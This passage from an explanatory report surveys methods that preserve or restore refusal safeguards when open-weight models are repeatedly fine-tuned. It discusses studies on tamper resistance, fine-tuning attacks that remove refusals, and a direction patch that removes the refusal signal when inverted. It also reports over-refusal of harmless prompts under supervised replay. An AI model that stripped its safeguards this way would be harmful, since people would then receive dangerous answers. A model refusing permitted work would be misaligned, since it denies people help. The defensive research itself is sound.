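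Replay mixes stored examples of an old behaviour into each new round of training. A maintainer can use the stored examples in two ways. Supervised replay trains the model on a safe written answer to each prompt. Distillation trains it to keep giving the same output as the original model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested both with one loss formula:

L = CE(f(X), Y) + β × CE(f(Xr), Yr) + α × MSE(f(Xr), Zr)

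Training adjusts the model f to reduce L. In the first term, X is a set of task prompts and Y the correct answers, and the cross-entropy CE is large when the model gives those answers a low probability. The second term is the same measure for the replayed prompts Xr and their safe answers Yr. The third is the mean squared difference (MSE) between the model's logits and the original model's logits, Zr. Logits are the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Setting α or β to zero removes the term it multiplies.

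The two replay terms have different targets. Suppose a model can start its answer to a harmful request only with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure". The original model assigns these logits of 1.4 and 1.0, so it has a 60% chance of refusing.

| Logits after editing | Chance of refusal | Supervised term | Distillation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.4 | 40% | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 1.4 and 1.0 (unchanged) | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
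| 4.0 and 1.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.38 |

The supervised term keeps falling as the model refuses more often. The distillation term is lowest at the original 60% refusal rate, so it pushes the model back toward that rate whether it refuses more or less often.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored 500 examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They mixed all 500 into the 5,000 examples for each task and ran the same chains of three edits as in their unprotected experiments. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts that the model refused.

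| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama-3 ASR | Llama-3 over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No protection | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Supervised replay made Mistral far safer than the original model, but it also made the model refuse two thirds of the hard harmless prompts. Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior, including its faults. The original and distilled versions of Mistral both fulfilled about half of the harmful requests. The original Llama refused most of the hard harmless prompts. Unprotected fine-tuning largely removed this tendency, but distillation restored it.

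None of these methods lowered task performance much. Mistral's final code completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without replay. A maintainer who tested only the new skills would therefore miss both the lost refusals without replay and the extra refusals with it.

More harmless examples in the store can reduce over-refusal. With both replay terms switched on, the researchers cut the share of harmful requests in the store from 70% to 50% and repeated two of the Mistral chains. In one chain, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and the ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0% and the ASR rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. The researchers did not vary the size of the store. Over three edits with three passes each, the model trained on every stored example nine times. After fifty edits it would have trained on each one 150 times, and nobody has tested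 how that affects its answers.

### Why keeping the refusal direction is not enough

On Mistral, preserving the direction in the model's activations that refusal may depend on was not enough to preserve refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far this direction had turned by the end of each chain, using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.976 after distillation, 0.718 after supervised replay and 0.737 after unprotected fine-tuning. The distilled version still fulfilled 46.7% of the harmful requests. The direction had turned about equally far in the other two, which were the safest and least safe versions.

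Llama's refusals also came to depend less on the direction the researchers measured after supervised replay. Removing that direction from the activations eliminated only 6% of refusals, compared with 71% after distillation. The model may have been using a different direction, or the same kind of signal in another layer. The researchers looked at only one layer per model, so they can't tell which.

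These results bear on RefusalGuard, a method designed to preserve the refusal directions. Asif and Amiri leave the original weights alone and train small modules that adjust the activations as the model runs. The training loss includes a penalty

‖P(h′ − h)‖²

where h is the activation before the adjustment, h′ is the activation after it, and P keeps only the part that lies along the refusal directions. The modules can therefore change the activations freely in other directions. Asif and Amiri report attack success rates comparable to those of the original safety-trained models. Because the method protects the original model's own refusal mechanism, there is no reason to expect it to improve a model that refused too little to begin with.

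### Keeping updates out of the safety subspace

SafeAnchor protects directions in the weights rather than in the activations. Guo, Wu and Yiu designed it for successive LoRA edits, and it has three parts.

The first part finds the changes that affect safety most. It takes 500 examples, both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, and calculates how each adapter weight affects the probability of the right answer. For each layer, the results go into a matrix

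F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log-probability for one example and N is the number of examples. The main eigenvectors of F are the directions in which a small change alters the safe answers most. SafeAnchor keeps enough of them to account for 90% of the total, which takes only about eight directions per layer. For one kind of matrix, that is eight out of 131,072. Together they form the safety subspace.

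The second part removes this subspace from each training step. If the columns of V are the safety directions and g is now the gradient on the new task, the corrected gradient is

g_new = g − V Vᵀ g

In the earlier example with two weights, the medical gradient was (3, −1) and only the second weight affected refusals. V is the single direction (0, 1), and the correction gives (3, 0). A-GEM gave the same answer, but it corrects a step only when the step conflicts with safety, while SafeAnchor always removes the safety component. Full removal made the new tasks harder to learn, so SafeAnchor puts some of the component back in layers where safety seems to matter less. It also adds a penalty for changing the model's output on the safety examples, and recalculates the subspace after each edit.

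The third part is a test after each edit, in which the model responds to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and a classifier counts the refusals. If the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the original rate, SafeAnchor trains the model for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current task. In five runs of three edits each, three of the 15 edits were followed by this extra training. The repairs took about five minutes each and raised the refusal rate from 86.2% to 88.9% on average.

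With all three parts, Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score fell from 91.4 to 85.2 after three domains and 81.6 after five. Without protection, it fell to 43.6 and 24.9. The average score on the three professional tasks was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for unprotected training. The whole process took about 1.3 times as long. Most of the protection came from the corrected gradients. Fully removing the safety component, without the refinements, gave a safety score of 79.6 after three domains, and the refinements raised it to 85.2.

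The earlier doubts about what these scores measure apply here too. The monitor and the final test both use HarmBench requests, so the repairs may work better on that test than on others. The evaluation also didn't test for over-refusal, which was the main drawback of replay on Mistral.

SafeAnchor also did much better than a simple form of replay, in which Guo, Wu and Yiu mixed 10% safety data into each domain's training set. With replay, the safety score after three domains was 64.8. That seems to conflict with the very low ASRs that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado got from about the same share of safety examples. The results may differ partly because refusals make up only a third of the SafeAnchor score. The teams also took their safety examples from different datasets, and the choice of examples may matter more than their number.

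The protected score still fell by about two points per edit. At that pace, it would reach zero at the 47th edit. If each edit instead removed the same percentage of the score, about 29 points would remain after fifty edits. Guo, Wu and Yiu note that they tested only models with about 7 billion weights and ran five domains in only one order. They also expect that a long enough sequence of edits could use up the directions that remain free for new learning, though they saw no sign of that after five edits.

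Another reason for caution about long chains is that SafeAnchor's output penalty compares each new version with the previous one, so a small loss in one edit becomes part of the standard for the next. The monitor compares refusals with the original rate, but it allows a 5% loss. In the replay experiments, distillation always used the original model's logits, so the standard stayed the same however many edits came before.

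### Protecting a single edit

*Unforgotten Safety* (December 2025) compares more methods but covers only one edit after safety training. Alssum and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 66.0%.

| Method | How it protects safety | ASR | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
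| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| DER | Distillation on stored safety examples | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| A-GEM | Corrects gradients that conflict with safety | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| LwF | Distillation on the task examples | 2.7 | 20.4 |
| MagMax | Merges the safety and task changes | 16.0 | 22.8 |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to important weights | 44.8 | 23.8 |

DER is the same kind of distillation that left Mistral with an ASR of 46.7%, but it worked far better here, probably because its target was a model that had just received thorough safety training. Alssum and colleagues also drew the stored examples from the dataset used for that training. People who maintain someone else's frozen model often don't have its safety data and have to find a substitute.

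DER lowered the score on the mathematics test by 2.8 points. It also increased over-refusal in a harder version of the experiment, where a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts with DER, compared with 3.0% with LwF and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. DER needed few safety examples. In the same harder version, cutting them from 250 to 50 raised the ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

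LwF needs only the safety-trained model and no safety examples, but it protected much less well when more of the training data was harmful. Its attack success rate was 2.7% with 10% harmful examples and 55.6% with 20%. DER's rate was only 4.8% with 30%. A volunteer who collects training data from the web and can't check all of it would be safer with DER.

A maintainer can also leave out the examples most likely to do damage. Bach and colleagues turned their finding about gradient sizes into a selection method, published in April 2026, which needs neither safety data nor the original model. For each batch of training examples, it works as follows:

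1. Calculate the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the average.
2. Calculate the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median size, up to 20% of the batch.

This leaves about 22 examples from a batch of 32 after the first step and six at the end. Over a chain of four datasets, the average attack success rate was 10.2% instead of 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.3% instead of 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Average task performance rose by 1.8 points on Qwen and hardly changed on Llama.

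Part of the benefit comes from training on less data. Training on a random fifth of the examples gave an ASR of 31.9% on Llama, which is nearly half of the improvement, and 31.1% on Qwen. The method adds 51% to the computation, and Llama's ASR of 18.3% with the method is still well above its original 3.2%. The method could also be a poor fit for tasks such as sorting documents into categories. The examples with the largest gradients mostly have very short answers, so the model might lose the examples that teach the task.

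### Patching a finished derivative

The methods so far require control of the training. Someone who downloads a fourth-generation derivative needs a repair that works on finished weights.

*Safety Direction Adapter* describes one. It runs harmful and harmless prompts through the developer's safety-trained model, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a safety direction v. The patch changes a weight matrix W in the derivative by

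ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

This multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the output is (5, 0). The part along v has length 0.6 × 5 = 3. With λ = 0.2, the patch adds 0.2 × 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) to the output, which increases the length of the part along v to 3.6.

The formula suggests two weaknesses. The patch can only strengthen a signal that is still there, so it should do little for a derivative that no longer produces the signal on harmful requests. It also strengthens the signal when a harmless request produces it, which could increase over-refusal. With λ = −1, the same file removes the signal completely, which is close to how people make models without refusals. The researchers therefore advise against publishing such directions without restrictions.

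Finding the direction takes one to two minutes on a single graphics processor for models with 1 to 2 billion weights. The patch can then be applied to every derivative of the same original model, as an adapter that users can remove. On the Llama-3.2-1B base model and seven derivatives, it raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, compared with 55.8 for the developer's own safety-trained version. The share of harmless requests answered fell by 2.1 points.

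Three of the eight models got worse on a combined score for safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability, which is not visible in the average. The results were also less favourable on larger models. On derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, safety rose by only 1.3 points and the share of harmless requests answered fell by 4.4 points. For Qwen3.5-27B, safety rose by 5.6 points and the share of harmless requests answered fell by 7.6 points. The choice of harmless prompts used to find the direction had a large effect. For Vikhr-Instruct, one of the three models that got worse, switching to ordinary Alpaca instructions turned a loss of 1.8 points on the combined score into a gain of 0.5 points.

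Two older methods improved safety by similar amounts on the same eight models but had different side effects. SafetyLock, which adjusts activations while the model runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but lowered the answer rate on harmless requests by 13.8 points. RESTA raised safety by 5.9 points and the answer rate by 1.6 points. It makes a deliberately unsafe copy of the original model, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds half the difference to the derivative.

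SafeLoRA instead corrects the saved adapters. It compares the safety-trained model with the version from before that training and uses the difference to determine which parts of each adapter to keep. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their finished chains. On Llama-3, it cut the average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the same setting left the ASR slightly higher than it was without correction. In a separate test on one Mistral chain, a stricter setting reduced the ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, about the level of the original model. A maintainer would have to find the right setting for each model by testing.

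More training is another option, and as the earlier repair with ten safety examples suggested, it may need very little data. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses 30 prompts to repair VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. The method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, has a judge score their answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well:

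θ_new = θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ_start)

Here g is the direction of improvement, α is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the last term pulls the weights back toward θ_start, their values before the repair. This pull protects the model's mathematical ability but doesn't restore the original safety training, because θ_start is the model that needs repair. The method needs no more memory than running the model, which suits volunteers. It lowered the rate of unsafe answers, but the same closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

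A repair may not last if more edits follow. Ung and colleagues found in 2024 that when a model goes through safety training and task training in sequence, safety suffers more if the task training comes second. This suggests repeating the safety step after every edit instead of doing it once.

### Starting again from the original weights

A maintainer can go back to M0 and train it on all the accumulated material at once, instead of repairing a long chain of updates. No study has directly compared this with a chain over several years of updates, and the nearest evidence is mixed.

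In the unprotected chains of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, training on science questions raised Llama's attack success rate less on the original model than at the end of a chain, but training on code raised it more. Making one large code edit instead of three small ones helped on Mistral but made little difference on Llama. None of these experiments trained on a mixture of all the tasks, as a real restart would.

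The main reason to restart from M0 is that the new version has none of the mistakes, merged-in faults or hidden triggers that other people added along the way. Restarting also lets a maintainer drop old facts and use better methods than existed when the earlier edits were made. The maintainer can then test the result against M0 and know that any difference comes from a single round of training.

Each yearly restart requires more training than the last because it uses all the examples gathered so far. Suppose a community gathers 5,000 new examples a year for ten years. A chain trains only on each year's new examples, for a total of 50,000. Restarting every year means training on 5,000, then 10,000, and so on up to 50,000, for a total of 275,000, or 5.5 times as many. This is affordable for a small model with LoRA but might not be for a model with trillions of weights, where restarting every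 few years would be a compromise.

The old data may also be missing, since few makers name it in their model cards. Without it, a maintainer can subtract M0 from the derivative to find the total change, but adding that change to M0 just recreates the derivative, including the damage.

Restarting can't fix anything that was already wrong with M0. Every restart of Mistral-7B-Instruct would begin with a model that fulfils about half of the harmful requests. Any jailbreak that works on the original, or trigger planted before release, would also return each time. A restart also doesn't prevent the new edit from doing harm, and on average the first edit did the most damage in the unprotected chains. A maintainer would still need replay or one of the other protections, and could use M0 as the target for distillation.

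### What the methods ask of a maintainer

A volunteer with a good graphics processor and some fine-tuning experience can use most of these methods. The methods differ more in their other requirements.

| Method | When to apply it | Safety data in the tests | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised replay | During each edit | 500 examples | None |
| Distillation | During each edit | 500 examples | The original |
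| SafeAnchor | During each edit | 500 examples and 200 test requests | A safety classifier |
| Gradient-based selection | During each edit | None | None |
| SafeLoRA | After training, with saved adapters | None | The original, before and after safety training |
| Safety Direction Adapter | After training | About 6,000 prompts | The original |
| Repair with 30 prompts | After training | 30 prompts | A judge |

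Public collections of safety examples exist, including WildJailbreak, which the replay experiments used. But a fixed collection goes out of date, as the model does. It won't include new jailbreaks or kinds of misuse, so somebody has to keep adding to it.

Even methods that need no safety data should be tested. SafeLoRA helped Llama-3 but not Mistral at the same setting, and gradient-based selection still left Llama-3.1 with an attack success rate (ASR) well above its original level. After every edit, a maintainer should measure both ASR and over-refusal on the original and new versions. Either measure can mislead by itself, since supervised replay on Mistral looks excellent if only ASR is measured, and unprotected fine-tuning looks like an improvement if only over-refusal is measured.

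The maintainer also has to want to preserve or repair the safety training. Doing so takes extra time, and users may notice only that the model refuses more often. If two volunteers publish updates of the same model and one refuses two thirds of borderline but harmless questions, many people will choose the other, just as many Stable Diffusion users stayed with version 1.5. People will probably adopt distillation and gradient-based selection more readily than heavy supervised replay, even though replay reaches a lower attack success rate.

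### Filters outside the model

A separate filter model can check requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user. This leaves the old weights unchanged, and one filter can serve every derivative. If the filter takes its rules as text, a maintainer can add a rule about a new kind of fraud by writing a sentence, without retraining either model. DynaGuard, one of the Qwen3 derivatives tested in *Safety Direction Adapter*, was built to check content against rules, so communities could make filters from frozen models too.

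Filters miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu report that Llama Guard, the classifier in SafeAnchor's monitor, had an F1 score of 92.1% at telling safe refusals from harmful answers. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure. On real traffic, false alarms can be the bigger problem because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its model fulfils 34 of the harmful ones. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers lets about three through. If it also blocks 5% of harmless answers, it stops 495 of them. The output filter in the retrieval experiments had a false-positive rate much higher than 5%.

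A filter also needs a way to recognize harm. One built from a frozen model may fail to flag content about a drug or software flaw that appeared after its training, unless the maintainer describes it in the rules. It is unlikely to detect a planted trigger that makes the main model write subtly flawed code, because the answer would look like ordinary programming help. It also does little to keep answers truthful unless it can check facts.

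Hospitals, schools and companies that run a model for other people can build a filter into the service and keep it updated, but someone running a model at home can leave the filter out. The repair method in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses a safety instruction in the prompt during training but removes it for testing, because users of open models can't be relied on to include one.

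## Can a developer release weights whose safeguards last?

No method tested so far reliably keeps a model's refusals in place when someone tries to remove them. Gaps in a model's knowledge last longer. Models pretrained on data with almost nothing about dangerous biology were slow to learn it afterwards, although a document in the prompt can supply the missing information.

Replay and projection protect a derivative only if its maintainer uses them. A safeguard that the developer builds in before release would also cover derivatives made by people who never think about safety.

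### Attackers and maintainers

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious from accidental changes. An attacker can choose whatever data, settings and length of training will remove a model's refusals, whereas a maintainer weakens them only by mistake.

Most tests of lasting safeguards simulate an attacker. A safeguard that passes will probably survive ordinary upkeep too, because harmless data rarely pushes a model towards harmful answers as directly as an attacker's data does. But a safeguard that fails might still survive years of translation work, so a maintainer learns little from the failure.

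### Training a model to resist later training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, then repeats two nested loops:

1. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. The outer loop measures how unsafe the copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

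The training minimizes

λ_TR × L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where θ is the original weights and attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack, averaged over several kinds of attack. L_TR is high when the attack has worked, and L_retain is high when the model has lost general ability. The two λs set the balance between them.

TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, because working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation. Suppose a model has one weight, 2.0, which the simulated attack lowers to 1.4. If the gradient of L_TR at 1.4 is −0.5, a higher weight would be safer. With a learning rate of 0.2 and λ_TR = 1, and leaving out the second term, the outer loop raises the original weight by 0.1 to 2.1. The same attack would then end at 1.5.

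The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. When the outer loop maximized the attacker's error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the error stayed low after that. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, which obstructed the whole simulated attack. For refusals, they rewarded it for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

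The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Guessing gives 25%. With TAR, the model scored 28.1%, and it averaged 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. The best of the other methods averaged 61.3% after the attacks. However, TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

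The results for refusals were much weaker. After five attacks, the model with TAR fulfilled 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found a software error that had made their test attacks too similar to the simulated ones. In corrected tests, the resistance was consistent for 500 steps but inconsistent by step 1,000. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most remained when a language model graded the answers instead.

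TAR could also create problems for honest maintainers. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on harmless data may perform badly in general if that data includes some material on a suppressed subject. A hospital that trains its model on papers about infectious diseases might have this problem.

### Attacks that go on for longer

An attacker who has the weights can train the model for longer than the developer planned for. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences and finds that all of them rely on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some protect the model against small changes to its weights or activations, and others against a short simulated attack. Some scramble the information about harmful requests held in the activations at release. The rest tie harmful training to a loss of general ability, so that the attacker ends up with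 a useless model. Nothing enforces any of these protections once other people have the weights.

The researchers then tested six of the defences:

| Defence | What the developer trains before release |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Refusals that hold despite small disturbances to the activations |
| VAA | Safe answers that hold despite small weight changes, with extra attention to the examples the model handles worst |
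| SAM-unlearning | Suppression of harmful answers that holds despite small weight changes |
| Booster | Weights on which a step of harmful training achieves less |
| CTRAP | A model that breaks down in ordinary conversation after a simulated harmful step |
| SDD | Fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests |

They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. They then trained every model, with and without a defence, for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples at each of three learning rates, which gave 72 defended runs and 12 undefended ones. At 21 checkpoints in each run, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests and 600 general multiple-choice questions. A judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful purpose.

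All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of training than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference by the end. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

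Some attacks also improved the model's general ability. Attacking Llama-2 protected by Vaccine at the highest learning rate raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and the share of general questions answered correctly from 45.1% to 53.7%. Other attacks damaged the model. When Qwen3 protected by VAA was attacked, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, and general ability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%.

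VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model answered only 42.5% of the general questions correctly at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and its score fell to 37.8% after the attack at the highest learning rate. With scores this low, people choosing a model to maintain for ten years would probably pick a different one.

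The researchers ran each combination only once, with one harmful dataset, and some of the 72 rises are too small to matter much. Still, the overall pattern fits earlier experience. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found resistance to several hundred at most.

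*A Few Steps Further* measures only resistance to a determined attacker, not the effect of harmless edits. Many such edits could also move a model out of the region that a defence protects, though not necessarily towards harmful answers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also remove texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as safe. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data.

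The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who can already run 100, but they expect that collecting good enough data would be the bigger obstacle.

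*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the missing knowledge explains this resistance. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. The researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, then briefly trained the model on questions about the missing subject. It then answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model in its published form. On new questions, the rewritten model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%.

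They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. A test of 293 training steps can't support so strong a conclusion, since O'Brien and colleagues ran thousands of steps and used scientific texts. The result is a serious warning about attackers, but it matters less for upkeep, because an ordinary maintainer has no reason to rewrite the weights in this way.

Developers may be able to strengthen the filtering of pretraining data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the pretraining data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered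 data.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression increased the training needed by a factor of 3 in the smallest model and 20 in the largest, with little effect on general text. These amounts of training are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because predicting medical prose is easier than answering expert questions and because these models were smaller.

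Glarou and Jaggi call this fine-tuning adversarial, but a volunteer updating a medical model would do the same thing. If a paper has about 7,000 tokens, 2.09 million tokens is roughly 300 papers, which a community could easily add in its first yearly update. Where a filtered subject is close to ordinary research, well-meant updates could therefore restore the knowledge.

### What filtering does not cover

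A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the filtered subject, each with a paper abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This weakens the safeguard in a frozen model that retrieves documents for current facts, because its protection then depends on what those documents contain.

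O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem by adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful material, but no model resisted fine-tuning and a helpful document together. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other safeguards for this reason. It adds that researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

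Filtering also can't replace refusal training. Almost any capable model can write a threatening letter, which takes no specialist knowledge that filtering could remove. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for toxic text, and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

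Maintainers often can't tell what a developer filtered. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Knowledge that comes back

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge after pretraining, which takes much less compute than training a new model. It often seems to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. RMU, a common method, replaces the model's activations on a chosen subject with something close to noise. In the TAR experiments, RMU cut the biosecurity score from 70.5% to 31.2%, but the fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 64.9% on average.

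Harmless training can bring suppressed knowledge back too. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites three studies of language models in which fine-tuning on data that contained none of the forgotten answers restored them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a mechanism. Text on a related topic may share more of the network with the old knowledge than with the training that suppressed it, so learning the new text also strengthens the old knowledge. This explanation covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, not pretraining.

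A maintainer could easily miss the return of dangerous knowledge, because a model can regain it and still refuse the requests in a standard safety test. The maintainer of an unlearned model would need to test for the suppressed knowledge separately after each edit.

### Safeguards under harmless fine-tuning

A few experiments come closer to what a maintainer does. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts. The first model's economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The second model, which had been trained to suppress chemical knowledge, improved at economics without regaining that knowledge. The fine-tuning was mild, with a learning rate one-tenth of that used in an attack they describe.

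O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles with the same settings they used in their attacks. The filtered models learned nothing more about the dangerous subject. The models that relied on circuit breaking quickly lost their protection, even though the articles were unrelated to biology.

Both experiments measured knowledge. The best evidence on refusals comes from *TamperBench*, in which Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each kind of fine-tuning and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its general ability. Average harmfulness reached 0.35 for the undefended model and 0.26 for a version with CRL, which trains a model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless requests apart. Most maintainers would do less damage than the worst of 40 attempts,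 but in a large community somebody will choose bad settings by chance.

Under malicious fine-tuning, the same two models each averaged 0.85. CRL therefore did not help against attackers but helped somewhat against accidents, and a developer who looked only at the attack results would have discarded it. This gives some support to the argument in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, that it is far too early to dismiss tamper-resistant methods.

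Another *TamperBench* experiment resembles the case of a maintainer who trains on unchecked web data. The training lasted at most 64 steps, and 2% of the examples were harmful. With Booster tuned for this case, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The researchers tuned and tested Booster against the same training, so it would probably do less well against other data.

Each of these tests covers a single round of harmless fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered models, so another team could put them through the three-task chains that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used. This would show whether the models still lack the filtered knowledge after repeated fine-tuning. It would not show whether refusals last, because these models were never trained as assistants and don't refuse requests in the first place.

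## What does the upkeep of old software suggest?

Nobody has maintained a language model for decades, but people have maintained software for that long, and researchers have measured what goes wrong. Many of the problems come from people changing code they don't fully understand and from fixes that don't reach every copy. Volunteers who maintain frozen models would probably behave in much the same way. The comparison is weaker for the models themselves, because nobody can read weights line by line and the original file never wears out.

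### Two ways that software ages

Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, published his first laws of software evolution in 1974. They apply to programs that people use in a changing world, such as payroll systems, rather than programs with a fixed mathematical task. Under the law of continuing change, a program used this way becomes steadily less useful unless people keep adapting it. Under the law of increasing complexity, those adaptations make it harder to understand and change unless someone does extra work to prevent this.

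These laws are generalizations from a limited number of projects. Godfrey and Tu reported in 2000 that the Linux kernel was growing faster and faster, though Lehman's work had led people to expect its growth to slow.

Continuing change fits frozen models well, since the file stays the same while facts, users' needs and jailbreaks change. Increasing complexity fits less closely, because a program usually gets longer as people add features, but merging an adapter into a model doesn't change its number of weights. The closest parallel is probably repeated knowledge editing, which makes the edited matrix grow in magnitude. Keeping the model usable then takes the extra work of rescaling the new values.

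David Parnas's *Software Aging* (1994) describes two causes of decay in programs. The first, "lack of movement", is the owners' failure to adapt a program to new needs. The second, "ignorant surgery", is changing a program without understanding its design. Each such change adds an exception to the original rules, and later maintainers have to know both the rules and the exceptions. Eventually, even the original designers no longer understand the program.

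Like old software, a model that nobody edits becomes outdated, and fine-tuning it to bring it up to date risks damage from changes made without understanding its design. This risk seems hard to avoid with models. A careful programmer can study a program's design before changing it, but even a model's developer can't identify the weights that produce its refusals. Retrieval avoids this risk by leaving the weights unchanged.

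### The Debian OpenSSL flaw

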